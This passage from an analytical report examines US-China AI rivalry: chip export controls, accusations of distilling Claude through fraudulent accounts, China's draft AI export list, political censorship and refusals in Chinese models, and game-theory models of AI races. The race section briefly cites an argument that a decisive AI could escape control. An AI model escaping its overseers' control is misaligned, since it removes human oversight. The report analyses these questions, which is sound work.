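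The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. American-owned data centres in these countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The list includes members of both WAICO and Pax Silica.

A scandal sped up the rule. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the episode has encouraged members of Congress who want stricter controls.

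### Security and "overstretching"

American officials argue that the chips are useful for weapons as well as business, and in the 2022 rule they cited military planning, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. This argument is stronger now because models can find and exploit flaws in software, and a country with more chips can run more of these models at once. Reuters reported in October 2025, based on patents and procurement records, that Chinese military institutes were using Nvidia chips and DeepSeek's models.

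China objects that this reasoning has no limit. Almost any advanced technology has some military use, so a government that blocks whatever might help a rival's army can block most of a modern economy. This is roughly what Xi meant in July by the "overstretching" of national security. The controls do affect many harmless users. A Chinese hospital can't buy a B200 to read scans, and since November a Thai university's supplier has needed a licence.

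Washington's conduct has made its case harder to defend. The government takes a quarter of the price of chips it had considered too dangerous to sell, but this payment does not reduce the danger. BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four buyers highlighted by the House committee are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. Trump also suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

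BIS defended the January rule by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, and supporters of the sales, including Huang, argued that China's developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy it. This reasoning is coherent, but it supports selling, and the November rule rests on the opposite argument. China's complaint therefore looks partly right, because although the danger is real, the United States has changed its restrictions for reasons that have little to do with it.

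### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls have left Chinese developers short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was chip bans rather than money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote far more to research. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited its service. These developers might exaggerate to impress investors or officials, but they have little reason to invent a shortage.

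The controls have had a smaller effect on Chinese models. Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months, which is a small lead after four years of controls, though nobody knows how large it would be without them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that it could buy legally before October 2023, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the later, stricter rules. Scarcity also led its engineers to use chips more efficiently, and they published much of what they learned.

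The controls helped Huawei find customers. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and James writes that domestic chips now dominate it. It is less clear whether the controls also sped up the development of Chinese chips, because China had been funding its own chip industry since long before 2022, and some buyers who might prefer Nvidia stay with Huawei because Beijing limits the H200.

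Banning American chips raises demand for Huawei's, but banning chipmaking equipment and memory keeps Huawei from meeting that demand. Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does, so the controls seem so far to have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market but not the means to supply it. If China learns to make its own advanced equipment and memory, the controls will look much worse.

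### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

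The accusations began soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from.

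Anthropic published the most detailed account that month. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

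On 23 April 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a memo to government departments that the government had information about industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign groups, mainly in China. He promised to share information with American companies and to look for ways to hold the groups responsible. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless on 24 April.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in the companies' private logs. The companies would also benefit from tighter restrictions on Chinese rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic described similar methods, and Anthropic's account was specific enough for the three firms to dispute point by point. DeepSeek has given a partial answer on R1, saying in material published with a 2025 *Nature* article that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used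 may have contained some.

Some deliberate distillation probably took place, and it is hard to believe that the accusation is entirely "groundless". It is unclear how much the distillation helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distilled answers can teach a model to write code or reason in steps, and even a small set of good answers can help a lot, but a developer still needs chips, data and skill to build the model that learns from them.

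It's also debatable whether distillation is theft. It breaks the companies' terms of service, and using fake accounts makes it worse. But the law on who owns a model's answers is unsettled, and American developers have trained their own models on books and websites without asking permission.

### Joint projects that can be confirmed

The CCTV reporter named none of the joint programmes mentioned in June, but there are real examples of Chinese and American companies working together:

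- **Apple and Alibaba.** Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China.
- **Cursor and Moonshot.** The American company Cursor, which makes software for programmers, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said this was part of an authorised commercial arrangement.
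- **Nvidia and Chinese robot makers.** Nvidia named Unitree, Fourier and XPeng in 2024 among the companies for which it was building a platform for humanoid robots.
- **Uber and Baidu.** The two agreed in July 2025 to put thousands of Baidu's driverless cars on Uber's service outside the United States and mainland China.

The reporter's claim is therefore loosely true. Most of these are deals between a supplier and a customer, and none involves a Chinese and an American company training a frontier model together. Several also began well before the May summit, so they are poor evidence of improving relations.

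### Shared research and software

Researchers in the two countries still write papers together. *Wired* examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, and found that 141, or just under 3 percent, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. The share was about the same the year before. But when the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI.

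In March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers announced rules that would have excluded institutions under American sanctions, including some Chinese researchers' institutions. They withdrew the rules after protests from China.

Software links the two industries more closely than joint papers do. Developers in both countries build models with PyTorch, a free toolkit that began at Meta. Since 2023, Huawei has been a leading member of the foundation that runs it. In the *Wired* sample, 106 papers with Chinese authors used Meta's Llama models, and 63 with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, so this exchange needs no licence.

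Distillation also happens openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's answers and released them for anyone to use. Its licence for R1 expressly allows other developers to do the same.

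## Does China's own conduct match the statement?

China's conduct matches Mao Ning's statement most closely on open models, which it still lets companies publish even when they are among the best in the world. But during 2026 it tightened control over exports of know-how, foreign takeovers and travel by its AI staff. Developing countries have received useful technology from China, mostly as customers and borrowers, and in its own plans China treats AI as a field in which to get ahead of others.

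### Open models

The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, as being surprised that Beijing still allowed companies to give away such a capable model.

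Webster (2026) warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against reading Xi's line as settled policy. Xi also asked for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to stay controllable, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI give "equal emphasis" to development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Beijing could stop a release, so it presumably judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

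Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks the danger of cyberattacks on China is more likely to do so. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials were already worried about this in early July, when they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

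### The October export list

Beijing acted publicly on its worries on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. In published answers (2026), the commerce ministry said it would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries set a 15 November deadline for public comments and told companies to register exports of these technologies from the day of the announcement until the final rules take effect.

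According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a model of any size would need a licence if its developer trained it on what China classes as "important data". A model would also need one if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. The compute threshold is about 30 times what DeepSeek V3's training took. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. But *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit.

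How a company takes a model abroad matters as much as the model's size.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
| Releases a restricted model's weights | Licence, close to automatic |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, can be automatic |
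| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |

The ministry also proposed exempting technology that is already public from the controls. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to CCTV, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The draft doesn't end China's openness, but it gives the government a regular opportunity to stop a release, and a licence that is close to automatic today could become harder to get.

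Beijing defends its export control list as routine. The commerce ministry noted that it had revised the list several times since 2001 and that other major economies have controls too, and said it was not targeting any country. It also cited the danger of AI that writes malicious code by itself, which is a good reason for caution. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted analysts who said China used to import most of its technology and now has some of its own to protect.

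Yuyuan Tantian also contrasted the draft with American policy, saying that the United States sorts countries into camps while China sets objective technical limits. This is partly right, since the United States does ban chip exports to certain countries. But the draft's 10²⁶ threshold is the same as the one in the Biden administration's abandoned rule on AI models, which exempted open weights altogether.

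The draft also favours WAICO members. The commerce ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing and joint rule-making. India or Mexico would have to join WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, to get the same treatment. That is hard to reconcile with Mao's "non-discriminatory" environment, although any country may join and extra help for poorer members is easy to defend.

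### Rare earths and other materials

Some of China's older export controls openly target particular countries. In December 2024 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. It also largely stopped sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers need. The Ministry of Commerce's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended the restriction on those three materials until 27 November 2026 but left the military ban in place.

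In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military and to anyone who would help strengthen it. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), a review by the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices, describes the ban as another measure aimed at a specific country and says Chinese controls are becoming more targeted. In August the commerce ministry tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to a Shenzhen government bulletin (2026).

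China's rare earth controls apply to buyers in every country. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers and parts suppliers in Europe and Japan had to stop some production lines, although their governments had not started the trade war China was responding to. In October 2025, China announced much wider rules that covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Buyers who wanted the metals for the most advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, would have needed case-by-case approval. A month later, China suspended these rules for a year as part of its truce with the United States.

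The commerce ministry replied that a licence requirement is not a ban and that it would approve legitimate civilian orders. It did approve many, but buyers had to wait, and some had to disclose sensitive details about their products and customers. American chip licences impose similar burdens. On materials, China therefore behaves much like the country it criticises, and its licensing rules hurt small buyers at least as much as large ones.

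### Takeovers and people

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its founders started the company in China, then moved it to Singapore in summer 2025, closing the Chinese offices and laying off staff. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

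Beijing gave national security as its reason, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), and said afterwards that foreign technology investors were still welcome. Governments often block foreign takeovers, and the United States would probably have stopped a Chinese company from buying a comparable American one. This case was unusual because Manus was by then a Singapore company. Beijing treated it as Chinese because its people and technology had come from China. The October draft also requires companies to register when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, so officials would hear of a similar sale sooner.

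The restrictions on people are harder to find in other countries. Bloomberg reported that since early 2026 leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. By late September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's report. Newtalk adds that this isn't a complete travel ban and may not apply to every family. The government has not published these rules, so the evidence comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

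A published regulation took effect on 15 September. It allows officials to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator told worried citizens that the measures target people involved in illegal activity and that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. This reply addresses one concern about the regulation but not Bloomberg's report, because the engineers and their children were not accused of anything.

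These limits could also damage the cooperation Mao called for, because researchers exchange a lot of knowledge at conferences and in foreign laboratories. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), also summarising Bloomberg, notes that ambitious engineers may now leave China early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

### Foreign AI inside China

Foreign companies must meet China's 2023 rules to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The service must uphold "core socialist values", and if it could influence public opinion, it must also pass a security assessment and register with the government. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit access themselves by refusing Chinese customers.

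Regulators may also be watching indirect use. InternetUA cites a Gizmodo report that the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, Chinese users' data would have gone to an American company, which a regulator could reasonably investigate.

Beijing is also pushing foreign chips out of projects it pays for. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had required new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia that July over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied building in any such flaws. Even if the chips have no hidden flaws, relying on them is risky for a Chinese data centre because Washington has blocked, allowed and taxed Nvidia's chip sales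 to China within a few years.

### What developing countries have received

The pledges Xi made in July run for five years, so it is too early to tell whether China will keep them. Its earlier promises are a better test. In September 2024 China promised ten AI training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. It held the first that month in Shanghai, for participants from nearly 40 countries, and others followed. Chinese accounts of these events describe who attended and what they visited, but rarely how participants used the training afterwards, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to send its staff.

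China has contributed much more through ordinary infrastructure. By common estimates, Huawei built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks, and people need a network to use AI services on their phones. Cheap Chinese phones also helped. This is probably China's largest contribution to AI in poor countries, although most of it predates the current models and China sold or financed it more often than it gave it away. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, found in 2021 that China's overseas development finance had included about 31 dollars in loans for every dollar in grants since the Belt and Road began.

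Independent researchers have looked most closely at surveillance systems. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, counted 73 agreements in 52 countries for Huawei's "safe city" systems, which link cameras to police control rooms. Huawei said crime fell by 46 percent in the areas of Kenya its system covered. Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall, followed by a rise. These figures give little support to Huawei's claim, though they don't prove that the system failed, since crime has many causes.

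In a 2023 paper on worldwide trade in facial recognition, Martin Beraja and other economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no similar pattern in American exports. The buyers chose these systems and many citizens want better policing, but a government can gain access to AI while its people lose some freedom. Mao's word "inclusive" doesn't distinguish between access for a government and freedom for its people.

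### "Pulling up the ladder"

On 9 September, a Xinhua reporter asked Mao about the charge that China looks after its own development while "pulling up the ladder" for the rest of the Global South. Mao replied, "China never pulls up the ladder from any country" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). She said that China had been building ladders, and cited Belt and Road infrastructure, affordable equipment and technology, shared expertise, and tariff-free access to the Chinese market. She added that the charge had "zero resonance" with Global South countries.

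Her examples are real. Cheap Chinese solar panels have brought electricity to many places that had none, and tariff-free access helps exporters. But most of her examples involve trade in finished goods, while the ladder in the metaphor stands for how countries learn to make such goods themselves. China, like South Korea before it, learned partly from foreign companies that built factories and trained local staff.

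The October draft makes this learning harder in solar power. It covers 12 solar technologies, including large polysilicon plants and some of the newest cells, but the commerce ministry said the controls do not apply to products made with them. An African country can therefore keep buying Chinese panels, while a Chinese company that wants to help it build an advanced factory may need a licence or be forbidden to help. Older methods remain free to export. The ministry said that solar technology has growing uses in space, defence and drones. That is true, but Washington justifies its chip controls in the same way, and the argument sounds much like the "overstretching" of national security that Xi condemned in July.

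The draft is more generous on AI, because open releases let other countries hold copies of the models. A country that prefers a closed Chinese model can rent access without Beijing's permission but may need it to keep a copy on its own servers. Mao's reply is therefore fairly convincing on AI, as long as licences for open releases remain almost automatic.

### Censorship in models used abroad

China's content rules apply to services for the public inside China. They expressly exempt companies that develop AI but don't offer it to the public there, so they don't require a company to censor a model it makes only for export. But training separate models for home and abroad costs money, and most developers release the same weights everywhere. Webster notes that Chinese models already contain some political discipline when companies release them.

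In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, two political scientists at American universities, repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI has an obvious interest in that result, but Pan and Xu's independent findings are consistent with it.

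How much this matters depends on what the AI is used for. It is unlikely to affect a hospital sorting scans or a factory checking welds. It could affect a school, newspaper or search engine, whose users may not realise that an answer has left something out. A student in Nairobi who asks about Taiwan or Tiananmen, for example, could get an answer shaped by Chinese rules that Kenyans had no say in.

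Under Beijing's 2023 Initiative, AI suppliers should not manipulate public opinion in other countries. Taken seriously, this would oblige Chinese developers to remove Beijing's political limits in countries whose laws don't require them. Chinese officials haven't drawn that conclusion, and the developers mostly haven't removed the limits.

Open weights partly remedy the censorship that China's own rules create. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors, and published the result. Someone with the skill and the computers can do the same for a newer open model. Users of a closed model can't, whether the developer is Chinese or American.

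### Self-reliance and the five-year plan

China's economic plans seem to treat AI as an area of competition. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders adopted their recommendations for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. These call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies. They also call for China to 抢占, or seize before others do, the "commanding heights" of AI's use in industry. The 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

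Open models are part of this industrial policy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which low prices and published weights attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen by March. The commission tends to see China as a rival, but a Chinese planner could accept Luong's account.

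Chinese officials would say that self-reliance is a response to American restrictions and compatible with cooperation. In one speech in April 2025, Xi told the party leadership that China must rely on itself in AI and also called AI an international public good. A country can consistently want its own chips and share its models. Mao warned about hostile competition, which arguably doesn't rule out ordinary commercial competition. The plan's language of seizing heights before others goes beyond ordinary commercial competition, though it is milder than much of what politicians in Washington say.

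### Military use

China's armed forces have aimed for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Most of the repeat winners were companies and institutes from outside the traditional state arms industry, so China's civilian and military AI are hard to separate.

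Open weights also help China's military. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the military can run an open model offline on classified data, and that no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Any other army can do the same with the same models, which is consistent with the idea of AI for all.

China's stated position is cautious. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that on 15 June Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, asked for a UN role in governing it, and said that weapons should remain under human control at all times. Yet in February, when 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles for the responsible military use of AI, neither China nor the United States was among them. The principles were not binding, so signing would have constrained China little. China's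 diplomats generally prefer the UN to such summits, which may explain the refusal better than any objection to the content.

### Interest or principle?

A sceptic would say that Mao's statement suits a country that can't buy the best chips. A government in that position gains if others come to see chip controls as unfair. Its companies also gain from releasing their models openly. Webster notes that they lack the chips to serve all their users and train new models at the same time, and they need fewer chips if users run the models on their own machines. Free models also put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

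The other reading is that China has believed this for a long time. Webster traces Xi's phrase about "open source and openness" to the 2017 plan, five years before the main American chip controls. In 2018 Xi wrote to the first World AI Conference that China was willing to share the results of AI with other countries. China's objection to technological monopolies by rich countries is older still. These dates are evidence against the idea that Beijing invented the principle after 2022, but they aren't conclusive. Washington had already stopped Intel from supplying some Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, and the 2017 plan's goals included Chinese world leadership as well as sharing.

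Under both readings, China would release open models and complain about chips for as long as it is behind, so more speeches won't show which is right. The difference should appear where sharing would weaken China's own position. In solar manufacturing and rare earths, where China is ahead, it has moved to restrict know-how. That is the best evidence so far, and it favours the sceptical reading. Its main weakness is that AI may be different, since software costs almost nothing to copy and China has so far kept releasing models that are nearly as good as any.

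Several future events would be more informative. If a Chinese company builds the world's best model and Beijing lets it publish the weights, the case that China is acting on principle will be much stronger. A refusal would support the sceptics, unless the model had clearly dangerous abilities that would make any responsible government hesitate. Reserving scarce chips for developing countries while Chinese companies were still short of them would also be evidence of principle. If Washington lifted its chip controls, another test would be whether Chinese officials still objected to monopolies in AI and Chinese companies still kept their best models open.

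All of these tests are harder to interpret because companies may open or close their models for commercial reasons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu kept its models closed for years and then began publishing some of them, apparently in response to the market. A Chinese developer that closes its next model may simply want to charge for it. The clearest sign of the government's own intentions would be the commerce ministry rejecting an application to release a model openly.

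## Does describing AI as a race make racing more likely?

Describing AI as a race probably makes racing more likely when each government would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If a government gains by racing no matter what its rival does, milder language won't stop it. There is good evidence that American companies have used talk of a race to resist regulation, but much weaker evidence that such talk has made anyone build AI less safely.

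Racing here means cutting safety work, or refusing joint limits, to build a more powerful system first. Researchers have worried since 2017 that describing AI as a race makes racing more likely, and Mao's objection to "contest and rivalry" fits that worry. If officials in Washington believe that Beijing is racing, they have a reason to drop rules that slow American companies and to distrust offers of talks. Officials in Beijing then see the United States racing and have the same reasons to do so themselves, so each side's belief about the other becomes more accurate.

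### From a warning in 2017 to "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is an early and influential account of this worry. The two Cambridge researchers wrote it in November 2017, a few months after China published its national AI plan. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning it. Talk alone could crowd out careful debate about how to develop AI, while an actual race would also encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they thought the race had some basis in fact, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and governments had announced ambitious goals.

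CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, made much the same point about armies. Scharre thought that falling behind was less dangerous for a country than everyone rushing unsafe systems into use because they believed they were in a race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he said the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remained one. He argued that there is no race unless both sides are trying to win, and found that the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West. In his view, the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was mainly between American companies. He accepted, however, that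 a lead in AI might one day become permanent.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that the leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a giant state project to build it. China's policy was mostly about getting businesses to use AI. They also said that competition between the two countries was inevitable for now, which is a more modest position than the word "fiction" suggests.

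Several later writers agree with much of this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that China is not obviously racing to build AI far more capable than people, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the race story becomes widely accepted. They point out that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's limits on travel by AI staff and its draft export list have since weakened that point a little, though both are much less strict than nuclear secrecy.

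Others accept the rivalry but dispute the race metaphor. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition real but thinks that moving as fast as possible and denying as many chips as possible could be worse than the threat this strategy is meant to meet. A writer for Lawfare objects that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race, since military technologies have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them. An author at the Lowy Institute similarly expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

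The most serious reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China may in fact be trying to win. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the plan's wording as cautious and notes that the companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is weak evidence that China isn't trying, because a country that can't buy enough chips would spend less even if it badly wanted to win.

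### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race could make AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

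A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on hostility, which runs from 0 to 1. At zero hostility, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, while at full hostility it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

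The table applies their formulas to a case with a maximum capability of 1.5. It shows the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams, levels of hostility and amounts of knowledge.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
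| Five teams, hostility 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Hostility between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. A team that wouldn't much mind a rival's success has little reason to risk a disaster to prevent it. Adding more teams usually raises the danger too, because each has more rivals to beat.

The effect of knowing teams' capabilities is less obvious. When nobody knows who is ahead, every team picks the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, since that is its best chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay in front. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3.

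This result complicates the case for governments being more open about AI. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing hostility through trust, shared technology and joint projects, but sharing technology also shows rivals how far each side has got. They admit that secrecy would make trust harder to build. Their result applies even when rivals' knowledge of each other's progress is accurate. Race talk that exaggerates a rival's progress could be worse, because it can make a leader cut back on safety to beat a competitor who isn't close.

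The model simplifies a lot by assuming that teams choose once, that they can't inspect each other or make an agreement, and that the first AI settles everything. If several countries can build similar systems a few months apart, winning matters less and they are less tempted to gamble. The percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they don't predict anything about real companies.

### A game with two players

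A smaller example shows when a change of beliefs can prevent a race. Two governments each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| A side's choice | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

In this case, a side that races alone gains an advantage but also risks disaster, so it does better if both sides hold back. The worst result for either side is to hold back while the other races.

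Let *p* be the probability that the other side will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, so *p* has to be above two thirds.

Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that the other side will hold back. Their expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so they hold back. A few speeches about winning the race then lower their estimate to 60 percent. The expected payoff is now 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so they start to race. The other side sees this and does the same. Each side then gets 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back.

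The payoff for racing alone might be 5 instead of 3 for a government that expected a decisive military advantage and little risk of disaster. Racing would then be better whether the other side held back (5 against 4) or raced (2 against 0), so even complete trust would make no difference. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and governments can escape it only by changing the payoffs. For instance, if a side that raced alone expected penalties worth 2, its payoff would fall back to 3 and trust would matter again.

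Much of the academic dispute is about which game describes AI better. RAND researchers have analysed the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, like the first game. They reason that if an AI is powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control, so a government that wants to survive should not race for it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also concludes that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

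The answer may differ between Washington and Beijing. Suppose China's payoffs are those of the first game, but American officials expect a payoff of 5 if only the United States races. Washington will then race whatever it expects Beijing to do, so even a sincere Chinese offer of restraint would not stop it. Beijing, knowing this, will race too.

The payoff for being left behind also affects how much trust each side needs. If it were 1 instead of 0 in the first game, each side would need to be only 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. The objection that AI has no finish line is therefore relevant to whether countries race, because a country that expects to catch up after losing a few months can take a greater risk in trusting the other.

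### How companies and officials use the word

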